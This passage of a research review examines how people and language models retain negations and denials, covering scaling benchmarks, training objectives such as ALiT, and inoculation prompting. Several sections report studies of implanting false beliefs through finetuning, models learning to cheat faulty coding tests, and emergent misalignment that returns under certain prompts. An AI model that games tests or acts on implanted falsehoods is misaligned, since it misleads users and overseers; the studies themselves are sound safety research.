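Psychologists have long asked whether people store a negated sentence as one meaning or as two parts. *“I am not guilty” vs “I am innocent”* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) describes a model for each possibility. In the schema-plus-tag model, someone who reads "Tom is not guilty" stores the idea that Tom is guilty with a "not" tag. The reader can later forget the tag and remember the opposite of what the sentence meant. In the fusion model, the reader stores the sentence as "Tom is innocent", so there is no separate tag to forget.

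To compare the two, they showed 51 students descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person", each followed by a second sentence, such as one about Tom's neatly folded clothes. The students had to decide quickly whether the second sentence fitted the first. The experiment was in Hebrew, which negates a concept just by putting a separate word in front of it. The result depended on whether readers had a ready concept for the negated meaning, as "innocent" is for "not guilty". When they didn't, the negated description made sentences that fitted the denied trait easier to process. An analysis of what people remembered also supported the tag model.

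An earlier experiment that Mayo and colleagues describe shows what a lost tag might look like. People watched a video of an apartment and then answered questions about its contents. Some questions were about objects that weren't there, such as a hat rack, and people correctly said they hadn't seen them. After a 20-minute distraction, they mistakenly recognized these objects more often than absent objects they hadn't been asked about. They had apparently remembered the objects but forgotten that they had denied seeing them.

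If language models store denials in a similar way, they should retain "not unsafe", which can become "safe", better than a denial of something with no natural opposite. This would resemble the difference between "not gas" and "not Madrid" in prompts. Operators such as "may" and "according to the ministry" would be especially easy to lose, because no simple assertion has the same meaning.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes offer some evidence about where a model stores such a tag. The probes couldn't detect the tag when it came before the alias, as in the standard setup, but could when it came after. This fits the reversal curse, the tendency of models to learn a connection only in the order in which the words appeared. By analogy, in "The bridge is not unsafe", the operator comes between the bridge and the danger, so recall from "bridge" might pass through it. In "The minister denied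 that the bridge is unsafe", the operator comes before both, so recall from "bridge" could miss it. In both orders, though, the tag affected how much the model learned, so a tag may affect training even if the model can't retrieve it afterwards.

### People who remember the correction

Research on corrected news reports gives reason to doubt that a lost tag fully explains the problem, even in people. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read that negligent storage of volatile materials had caused a warehouse fire, and later read a retraction. The participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the original explanation when answering questions about the fire. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this "continued influence effect"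 occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, so they can't simply have lost it.

One explanation is retrieval failure, in which people remember both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the retraction takes effort. The other is that they never fully revise the picture of events they built around the claim. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested this with 435 people, who read about a waterworks that had closed because of dead fish. The report first blamed a company for dumping chemicals and then retracted the accusation. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger.

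When readers learned who the source was just before each statement, the source's credibility affected both how they understood the event and how much they still blamed the company at the end. When they learned it only afterwards, credibility didn't affect how much they blamed the company, even though they found out well before giving their final judgments. If the effect came entirely from what people retrieved when making those judgments, learning the source afterwards should have mattered too. The results therefore favor incomplete revision, although it couldn't explain some other effects that Hey and colleagues found.

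A language model with incomplete revision, unlike one that had lost the tag, would correctly report that the minister denied the danger. It might even say that the bridge was safe, but still advise lorry drivers to take another route. Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city experiments show that direct answers and decisions can disagree in this way, though the errors after correction didn't look like a surviving false belief. They compare their bushfire result to human memory, in which the gist of a text outlasts exact details such as numbers. That comparison gives no reason to expect operators to disappear, because whether the police arrested someone is surely part of the gist.

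*Did he or didn't he?* reports that the human evidence is mixed for retracted claims about what a person is like, possibly because such claims often don't fit into a connected story. Negation can also weaken memory of the content itself. In *If you negate, you may forget*, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) accept that people tend to lose the "not" and remember the rest, but they find that people remember something less well after repeating it in negated form than after repeating it affirmatively.

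Reminders of a retracted claim probably also affect people and models differently. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a retracted claim influenced readers less when the text explicitly reminded them of it, perhaps because the reminder helped them notice the conflict. For a model in training, repeating the claim provides more practice at predicting its words. If the spill-over matters, a reminder that helps people could increase the claim's influence on a model.

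### Missing ability or missing pressure?

The most serious objection to the explanations from composition and frequency is that pretrained models can already compute negation. Zhou and colleagues found parts of Llama that compute it, even when other parts then favored the wrong answer. The models in Slocum and colleagues' study easily recognized a disclaimer in the prompt, but training them on documents with the same disclaimer still implanted most of the documents' claims. The failure in training was therefore not due to an inability to understand the disclaimer.

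Training may not have pushed them to use that ability when storing the claim. A model can predict the next word of a denial without working out what the denial implies. If it correctly predicts "unsafe", its loss on that word is low whether or not it will later tell someone that the bridge is safe. If pretraining text rarely contains both a denial and another passage that depends on it, training would do little to connect the two. This extends the argument about the output layer to the whole network and doesn't depend on any particular arrangement of vectors.

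The first stage of the tag experiment applied this kind of pressure, because its questions rewarded the model for using one tag's definitions and not the other's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model may have come to treat the tags rather like "is" and "is not". They add that this doesn't explain why the difference carried over to new definitions, because the loss didn't explicitly encourage it in either stage. Their side experiment with the words "is" and "is not" skipped the first stage and had mixed results. The contrast fits the idea that knowing what a word means isn't enough, but the two experiments weren't designed to be compared.

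The effect was also small, so this kind of pressure may reduce the problem without removing it. A random tag that marks a bad source is simpler than a negation, because a model can just discount the tagged text, whereas to learn from "not unsafe" it has to believe the opposite of "unsafe".

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could train a model on denials of claims about invented bridges, so that it has no previous beliefs about them, using only wordings that it interprets correctly in a prompt. If the model retained the negation after training on these denials, but not after training on denials whose wording it misreads, the problem would lie in its general skill with operators, and composition or frequency would be the likely cause. If the model still came to treat the denied claims as true, experiments on other copies of it could show why.

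| Training for each copy | What a lower belief rate than in the first copy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Denials about the test bridges | This copy sets the level for comparison |
| The same denials, with the word "unsafe" left out of the loss | Practice at predicting the word had raised belief |
| The same denials, after training on other bridges with questions whose answers depend on the denials | The model had lacked pressure to use the negation |
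| As in the row above, but with questions about the bridges' age or color | Practice with questions about bridges is enough |

Leaving "unsafe" out of the loss might stop the model from learning anything about the bridges, so the researchers would need to train another copy on plain assertions with the same word left out of the loss. If that copy came to believe the assertions, the omission alone would not explain a lower belief rate after the denials.

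Each copy should also answer questions about what the minister said. If a copy reports the denial correctly but still calls the bridge unsafe, that would be evidence against the idea that the tag was lost. If it reports only that the minister said something about an unsafe bridge, that would suggest the tag was lost.

Success in the third row would not show how the practice had worked. It might reduce the spill-over from the denied words, or it might leave the spill-over unchanged and teach the model to check for a denial before it answers. Measuring the gradients of new denials before the model trains on them, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did for their definitions, could distinguish these two explanations. If practice reduced the spill-over, a training step on "The minister denied that the bridge is unsafe" should raise the probability of answering "yes" to "Is the bridge unsafe?" less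 than it would without the practice, and might even lower it.

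## Do larger models keep operators better?

A larger model might read operators better without learning them better from its training text. In early results on reading, larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tests of negation.

### More knowledge, more mistakes

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". They measured how often the models' top predictions were words that would make the sentence false, such as "medicine", and gave confident predictions more weight. Among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest made the fewest such errors. The largest of these had an error score of 0.083, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.172.

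This score counts only words on a fixed list, so an irrelevant continuation isn't counted as an error. A small model that hasn't learned that expectorants are medicines is unlikely to produce that answer, with or without the "not". At least part of the trend is therefore probably due to how many facts the models had learned.

Truong and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on negation. Among the smaller models, size made almost no difference. Training models to follow instructions helped more. On one dataset, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-3 scored 52.5% and InstructGPT, an instruction-trained version, scored 76.7%. FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-trained model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, scored 77.0% with a prompt that mentioned negation.

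Truong and colleagues conclude that instruction training matters much more than size. Their results support this less consistently than their conclusion suggests, since FLAN-T5 beat GPT-3 on only two of the five collections of this kind. InstructGPT also did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the collection about categories, where "not" reverses the direction of an inference. For example, owning a dog implies owning a mammal, but someone who doesn't own a dog may still own a mammal.

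### How two improvements can produce a U

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain how a model can get worse at a task while improving at every skill it requires. Their questions had two possible answers. For "Child does not want?", the choices were "love" and "marriage", and "marriage" counted as correct. They split the task into two skills, answering the original question and telling the negated question apart from the original.

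Let q be the share of original questions that a model answers correctly, and let s be the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the original. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

accuracy = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

The first term covers cases where the model answers the original question correctly and reverses its answer when the question is negated. The second covers cases where it gets the original question wrong and also ignores the "not", so its two mistakes produce a correct answer.

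Zhang and colleagues found that q rises fairly steadily with scale, while s stays near zero and then rises suddenly. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | Original questions right (q) | Chance of heeding the "not" (s) | Negated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Small | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Medium | 70% | 5% | 32% |
| Large | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Largest | 90% | 95% | 86% |

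Raising q by one percentage point changes the accuracy by 2s − 1 points, so more knowledge lowers the score when the model applies the "not" less than half the time. Larger models would do worse in a test of only the first three models and better in a test of only the last three.

From smallest to largest, the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%, which matches the falling half of a U-shaped curve. With a hint in the prompt, they scored 55%, 47%, 35% and 51%, which matches the whole curve. The decline looks steeper than it would on a random sample, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 test questions from those whose original versions larger models answered better.

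The rise on the right also doesn't always come from size. In a later series of OpenAI models, accuracy rose from 31% to 56% and then 71% across three versions of davinci that differed in training. Between the first two versions, the ability to tell negated questions from the originals rose from 51% to 95%. With the hint, it rose from 50% in the next smaller model to 94% in davinci, so size can matter too.

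Even then, detecting the "not" wasn't enough to answer correctly. The first davinci in that series got 88% of the original questions right and told the two kinds of question apart with 94% accuracy. From those scores, the formula predicts about 79% on the negated questions with the hint, but the model scored 49%. Zhang and colleagues intend the formula to explain the shape of the curve, not to predict exact scores. The gap resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in newer models, whose preferences moved in the right direction but often not far enough to change the answer.

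### Recent models of different sizes

Larger models did better on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" in the one model family that Yoon and colleagues tested at several sizes. Gemma 3 changed its answer in 39% of cases at 4 billion parameters, 47% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion. The trend was less regular on some of the six collections, such as the questions about invented families, where the rates were 66%, 50% and 70%.

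These rates also come from different sets of questions, because each model's rate includes only the questions it first answered correctly without the negation. The smallest Gemma answered 33% of the originals correctly and the largest 45%. The larger model may be less confident on the extra questions it answered correctly, and models repeat an answer less often when they are less confident in it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the difference in questions.

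Differences between model families can be as large as those between sizes. On the four collections without images, Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer 49% of the time on average and Llama 3.1-8B only 29%. This gap is slightly larger than that between the smallest and largest Gemma on the same collections (39% and 57%). Neither commercial model did better than the largest Gemma. Across all six collections, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%.

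Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, compared models of different sizes on words such as "might", "probably" and "must". In one prompt, they state that Savir might be at a party and ask whether Savir will probably be there. The right answer is no, because a possibility need not be probable. Many models mostly gave the same answer whatever the question, so the researchers computed accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", then used the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, and guessing scores 50%.

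| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Lower of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 41%, 13%, 40%, 52%, 59% |
| Gemma 4 | 2 and 4 (effective), 12, 31 | 23%, 47%, 61%, 68% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 10%, 21%, 27%, 40%, 38%, 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7, 14, 32 | 0%, 7%, 22% |

Larger models mostly did better within each family. One exception was gpt-oss, whose 120-billion-parameter version scored 53%, against 59% for the 20-billion one. The smallest Gemma 3 also scored higher than the next size up, but only because its answers were close to random, whereas the larger model nearly always answered "yes". Size was again a poor guide across families. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57%, below the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

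In the same study, some capable models scored low on questions containing "not", but this may reflect better reading of English and shouldn't count as evidence that larger models lose negation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 79% of questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but on only 18% of those that began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The smallest Qwen 3 scored 35% and 36%. In ordinary English, people would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" if he might, but Hasan and colleagues counted that answer as wrong. Always answering "yes" would have been right on about 27% of these questions, so a score of 18% suggests that Sonnet was following their usual meaning.

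### What reasoning adds

Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it as low as possible, so their results are for direct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning by putting solved examples in the prompt, with or without written reasoning. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3 and the first davinci model in the later series.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | Later series |
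|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33% | 31% |
| With solved examples | 22% | 9% |
| With solved examples that include reasoning | 65% | 89% |

The examples alone made both models worse, so the written reasoning must account for the improvement. The two later versions of davinci reached 98%. Reasoning didn't help the smallest GPT-3, which scored 54% on the question alone and 48% with reasoning. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they can use their own reasoning.

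These models are several generations old. Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles show that later reasoning models can still write down a condition and then explain it away. But current systems can also handle far longer arguments in which every operator matters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

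A lost operator can invalidate such a proof. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but "There is a number larger than every number" is false, although they differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". If a step depends on the first and the model writes the second, the checker will reject the proof. A system that produces a proof of this length must therefore be able to process negations and quantifiers at least some of the time.

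That result is compatible with the answer "Madrid". Lean marks exactly what each "not" applies to, whereas an English reader has to work it out and may suspect that the "not" is a mistake. The checker also catches errors so the system can correct them, which means we can't tell from the finished proof how often its first attempts lose an operator. A model that answers an odd question quickly has neither Lean's explicit notation nor a checker. It would be useful to run Yoon and colleagues' questions on the same models with and without reasoning.

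Reasoning may help a model less with denials it saw in training than with denials in its prompt. A model can reread an article in its prompt as it reasons, but it can use a denial from training only if it stored the denial in a form it can recall. The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted mostly survived longer reasoning, but their documents asserted those claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning can recover a stored denial.

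### Size and learning in the weights

Belief rates alone could give a misleading picture of how size affects learning from denials. A larger model may learn more from any text, including the content of a denied claim. The increase in belief after a denial should therefore be compared with the increase after a plain assertion at the same size:

share of the operator lost = (b_denied − b_untrained) / (b_asserted − b_untrained)

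Here b is the belief rate of each copy of the model. Suppose the rate is 10% in both models before training. In the small model, it rises to 20% after denials and 30% after assertions, so that model loses half of the operator's effect. In the large model, it rises to 40% after denials and 90% after assertions. The large model believes the denied claim more often but loses only three eighths of the operator's effect.

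In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of several sizes on the same training text, though they measured something simpler. They finetuned the models on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good". A small share of these sentences used "does not suggest" instead. The researchers then tested whether the models could complete both kinds of sentence for a review.

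When one sentence in 10,000 was negated, larger models did worse on the negated sentences. At one in 1,000, performance fell and then rose as models got larger, and at one in 100, larger models did better. With three training passes instead of one, performance fell and then rose with size at one in 10,000, and improved steadily at one in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss on the common sentences first and on the rare ones only later. On this account, a larger model can learn the wrong habit more thoroughly if its training text has too few negations. The experiment tested the general skill of using "not", but did not test whether a model remembers that a text denied a particular claim.

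Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with random source tags on Pythia models of different sizes. The tendency to learn more from definitions with the reliable tag first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Of these results, this one comes closest to learning an operator, because the tag changed how much the models learned from later text. But the task also required knowing facts about famous people, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The researchers expected larger models to do better for that reason, so the trend may not reflect a better ability to learn from tags.

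A larger model may also answer better after training because it reasons better with what it recalls. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared how performance changes with model size when a task description is in the prompt and when the model has seen it only in training. They argue that if performance rose much faster with the description in the prompt, most of the improvement after training could come from better reasoning rather than better recall.

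The "never" documents about Claude didn't work on the smallest model that Hu and colleagues trained. This is weak evidence that size helps a model learn a denial, because that model had trouble giving coherent answers.

The effect of size is hard to isolate even with plain false statements. In Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city game, training on false statements made Qwen2.5 choose the false capital more often, by 14.4 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 1.5 billion and 3.1 at 3 billion. But the smallest model won only 57% of games even after training on true capitals, compared with 89% and 91% for the others, so it may have been more easily misled because it was worse at the game. The pattern also doesn't hold across model families. The increase was 10.3 points for Gemma-2-9B but only 1.7 for the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. The models also differ in pretraining data and post-training,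 and the comparison can't separate those influences from the effect of size.

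## Does the format of the data or the training objective change what is learned?

Sentences that deny the same claim can train a model differently. For example, "It is false that Ann won" and "Ann did not win" report the same result, but in next-token training the model predicts "Ann" after the denial in the first sentence and before it in the second.

| Target word | Words before it | What the training step makes more likely |
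|---|---|---|
| false | It is | "false" after "It is", whatever the topic |
| won | It is false that Ann | "won" after Ann's name, in a sentence already marked as false |
| did | Ann | "did" after Ann's name, at the expense of "won" |
| not | Ann did | "not" after "Ann did" |
| win | Ann did not | "win" after a negation about Ann |

In the first sentence, the model predicts "false" before it has read anything about Ann, so that prediction can't teach it to connect the falsehood with her. After that, "false" is only part of the context when the model predicts "won", and nothing trains the model to recall it from Ann's name. In the second sentence, "not" comes after her name, so the model is trained to predict it with her name in the context.

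The word "did" also matters, because a training step lowers the logit of every word other than the target in proportion to that word's probability. If "won" has a probability of 20% after Ann's name, a step with "won" as the target raises its logit by 0.8 units, while a step with "did" as the target lowers it by 0.2. So the second wording makes the model less likely to produce the claim, but this effect is weaker than the opposite effect of the first wording, and it shrinks as "won" becomes less likely. The second wording also still trains the model to predict "win" after "did not", which may make "win" more likely in contexts without a negation.

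If the training text says "It is false that Ann won", adding "It is true that Cleo won" doesn't help much by itself. "Won" follows the name in both sentences, so a model can predict it equally well without distinguishing "true" from "false". The pair becomes useful when later words depend on the operator, here "true" or "false". If the sentence about Ann is followed by "The medal went to Bea" and the one about Cleo by "The medal went to Cleo", a model that ignores "false" will assign too much probability to Ann getting the medal, and its loss will be higher. Examples without an operator such as "not" also prevent the opposite mistake, because a model trained on text where "did" is always followed by "not" could learn to deny everything.

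### Teaching a model to obey a tag

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows that training can teach a model to believe whatever a frame contains. The frame was a tag containing a claim, followed by a document that treated the claim as true. The researchers left the tag out of the loss, so the model was conditioned on it but not trained to predict it. Unlike "It is false that", the tag helped the model predict much of the text that followed.

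The researchers then put new false claims in the tag and asked Qwen3-8B simple questions about them. The belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When they counted only answers that never cited the prompt as the source, the rates were about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000.

More text about the same facts helped less. With 40 training facts, the rate of belief without citing the prompt rose from 8% to 21% with one document per fact, and to 32% with 500 documents per fact. Some of the success with new facts came from their similarity to the training facts, since the same language model had written both. On false claims from two public collections, the rate was about 16% after 100 training facts and 60% after 4,000.

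Since the model had never trained on the test claims, it must have learned a general rule about the tag. This rule is a reading skill, even though it is stored in the weights. The experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can teach a model to follow a frame if the text after the frame depends on it. It doesn't show that a model could learn an equally general rule for a frame that denies its content, because this tag asserts its content.

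The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged claims about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. The researchers count this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the claims as its own knowledge. For attribution, it is arguably the better result, because the model used the claims and usually cited their source.

However, when the researchers trained only on tagged documents, the claims also affected the model's answers when the tag was absent. The model scored 57% on belief with the tag at the best learning rate, and 56% without any tag at the lowest learning rate. The researchers therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, together with the original model's answers. Like the sentences without "not" in the Ann case, these examples show the model what to do when the operator is absent.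 With the settings they adopted, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level.

### What happens to the model's sense of reality

Training a model to accept thousands of falsehoods might make it accept anything. To check, the researchers asked the model whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was "real or fictional" and measured the probability of each word. Their score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

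| Model | Score with famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | Score with newly invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| Trained on one false claim without a tag (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 |

The models still gave real things a high probability of being real, but their scores fell because they accepted more invented ones. The original model gave invented things a 1% probability of being real, compared with 12% for the tag-trained model and 34% for the models trained without a tag. The tag-trained model distinguished real things from invented ones better than the models trained without it, even though it trained on many false claims and they each trained on only one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tag, because the tag-trained model also trained on documents about true facts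 and on the original model's answers to ordinary requests.

The training made the models less likely to represent false statements as false even outside the tag, and the tag strengthened the effect. The researchers counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among those they could decode from the models' middle layers. For false statements placed in the prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell almost to zero.

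### Leaving words out of the loss

Slocum and colleagues also left a frame out of the loss, but theirs was a meaningless marker at the start of every document in their standard recipe. Adding this marker made the trained models less likely to mention the implanted claim in unrelated conversations, but had little effect on how firmly they believed it. When the researchers trained on the marker as well, belief fell, especially on questions about the claim's consequences. It isn't obvious why training a model to predict a fixed marker would weaken its belief in the claim.

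They also tried generated conversations instead of documents. Developers usually mask the user's messages, so that the model learns only to write the assistant's replies. With that masking, belief was weaker than after training on documents, but it was about as strong when the researchers trained the model on both sides of the conversation. The model read the same words in both cases, so reading the user's messages without being trained to predict them was not enough for the full effect.

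The user's messages didn't necessarily contain the claim. In one example, the user only asks for sources on professional baking temperatures, and the assistant supplies the false figure of 450°F. The unmasked messages may have helped by giving the model more practice with the topic, or just more training. But the result suggests that it matters who states a denied claim. If a user writes that Ann won and the assistant replies that Bea did, masking the user's message removes any direct practice at predicting the false claim. The model still gets that practice if the assistant repeats the claim to deny it.

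### Training on the change that "not" makes

Changing the training objective can strengthen a model's existing response to an operator such as negation. Yoon and colleagues found that negation usually moved Gemma 3-12B away from "Madrid" but often not far enough, so their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), trains the model to make a larger change in the same direction.

It starts with a frozen copy of the model. Let ℓ(original) be the copy's logits for the first token of the answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" and ℓ(negated) its logits when the question contains "not". The target logits are

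target(β) = ℓ(original) + β [ℓ(negated) − ℓ(original)], with β ≥ 1

The method chooses the smallest β at which some other answer beats the original one by as much as the original answer had beaten its nearest rival, up to a maximum of 20. For example, suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, while on the negated question they score 8 and 7. Negation has lowered Madrid by 2 and raised Paris by 1, but Madrid still wins. Madrid originally led by 4, so the target must put Paris ahead by 4:

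(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, so β = 8/3

This gives target scores of about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. If Paris had scored 9 on the original question, the same change would already have put it 2 ahead, more than the required lead of 1, so β would have stayed at 1. The correction is therefore larger when the model is more confident in its original answer, which is also when it most often repeats that answer.

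The loss is

L = KL(model's distribution after the negated question ‖ target distribution) + λ L_orig

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. L_orig penalizes changes to the model's answers when there is no negation. Without it, a model might reduce its loss by making "Madrid" less likely whether or not the sentence is negated. Yoon and colleagues set λ to 4.

They compared ALiT with three other objectives, adding the same penalty to each. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of a chosen alternative, y₊:

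L_SFT = −log p(y₊ | negated question)

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer, y₋, token by token. For an answer of one token,

L_UL = −log(1 − p(y₋ | negated question))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rewards the model for preferring y₊ to y₋ by more than the frozen copy does:

L_DPO = −log σ(γ [r(y₊) − r(y₋)])

Here r is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and γ sets the scale. For supervised finetuning and DPO, the alternatives were answers taken from other questions of the same type.

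All the methods used training pairs from one collection of factual questions. In the table, the first number is for new questions from that collection and the second is for the other five collections.

| Method | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58%, 47% | 100%, 97% | 91%, 80% |
| ALiT | 97%, 85% | 100%, 98% | 87%, 76% |
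| Supervised finetuning | 97%, 87% | 100%, 99% | 8%, 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100%, 89% | 54%, 58% | 75%, 84% |
| DPO | 100%, 99% | 43%, 53% | 74%, 84% |

After supervised finetuning, the most common answer in a category made up about 92% of answers on the first collection, so diversity, defined as 100% minus that share, was about 8%. Repeating a stock answer works except when it is the answer to avoid. In those cases, supervised finetuning made the model worse, reducing the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%. Unlikelihood training penalizes an answer such as "Madrid" without indicating what to say instead, and the model often replaced it with something that wasn't a city. DPO had the same problem even though it provides an alternative, possibly because a model can satisfy the objective just by making the original answer less likely.

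ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Yoon and colleagues also report that it changed more answers than before, both when the stock answer was the one to avoid (40%) and when it wasn't (67%). Those two rates can't average to the 85 to 97% in the table, so they must come from a different sample or weighting, and only the increase seems reliable.

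The experiment trained one model on the same four forms of negation that appeared in the test. It may also have trained the model to take odd questions with "not" literally, which would raise the scores without improving its understanding of negation. ALiT amplifies the model's existing response to "not", so it depends on that response being in the right direction. ALiT also trains the model to answer negated questions. A similar objective might help a model learn from denials, but this experiment didn't test how the model answers questions about a claim after training on a denial of it.

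### Instructions that limit what a model learns

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training to change how a model behaves once the instruction is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

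The same approach can limit harmful habits. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that passed the visible test but didn't solve the problem. Asking for such code in the training prompts made the models less likely to write it when not asked to. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the result isn't explained merely by a difference between the training and test prompts. In four of five cases, instructions that elicited the unwanted behavior more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, none of the instructions elicited the behavior.

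Tan and colleagues think that the instruction works by making the behavior less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the researchers measure how much an instruction explains a response y with

A(y) = log p(y | prompt with the instruction) − log p(y | ordinary prompt)

Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 1% after an ordinary prompt and 50% after the instruction. Then A is 3.9, and the training loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The model needs only a small update to predict the answer, and that update is made with the instruction in the context.

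This may partly explain why disclaimers prevented belief in some of the claims Slocum and colleagues tested. A warning that a document is false makes an absurd claim much less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it, but the warning makes little difference to a plausible claim, which isn't very surprising to begin with. This can't be the full explanation, because the longer disclaimer and the facts tag both revealed the claim in advance, and models still learned from the text that followed.

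Inoculated models also keep some of what the instruction was meant to exclude. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. After inoculation, the misalignment no longer appeared in ordinary tests, but prompts that resembled the training instruction brought it back, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

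When a prompt that reverses an instruction still triggers the behavior, the model seems to have lost the negation. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that the most effective triggers produced internal states similar to those produced by the original instruction. If a model represents an instruction and its negation similarly, either could trigger the behavior. Sharing words with the instruction isn't enough to predict whether a prompt will trigger it.

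### When documents replace the instruction

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on documents that explain how it should interpret later training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, where the model learned to cheat.

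The documents appeared to work at first. The trained model described reward hacking favorably, kept that view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents or any inoculation scored 0.25 to 0.36. A similar message in the training prompts did prevent the misalignment.

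In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Models that trained on these documents and then learned to cheat did judge actions this way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one. They also suspect that the first set of documents strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. One would expect that if the model learned the association but lost the denial, because text arguing that two things don't belong together still mentions them together. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, and the documents also gave the model information about how to cheat.

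O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by using documents to give a new token a meaning. The documents described AI systems that behaved unsafely in a context marked by the token and normally elsewhere. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then on risky advice with a prompt that placed the model in the marked context. When tested without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompt but without the documents. Other forms of misalignment fell from 41% to 17%.

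O'Brien and colleagues included the token while their model learned the bad behavior, whereas Jose and Stastny relied on what their model had learned beforehand. This could explain the different outcomes, though the models, behaviors and training methods also differed. Perhaps documents can teach a model what a frame means, but the frame still has to appear in later training to limit what the model learns. Even when the token was present, it didn't limit learning reliably. The benefit didn't carry over consistently to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, ordinary inoculation prompting worked better against risky advice, and prompts resembling the training prompts brought back some of the misalignment even without the token.

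## Does the architecture make a difference?

Most of the models in the training experiments above predict text from left to right, which involves two design choices. Their architecture includes a causal mask that stops each position from attending to later ones, and their training objective is to predict the next word. Either choice could affect how well a model learns an operator. Well-known models often differ in both, so comparing two of them rarely shows which one mattered.

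### A denial that comes too late

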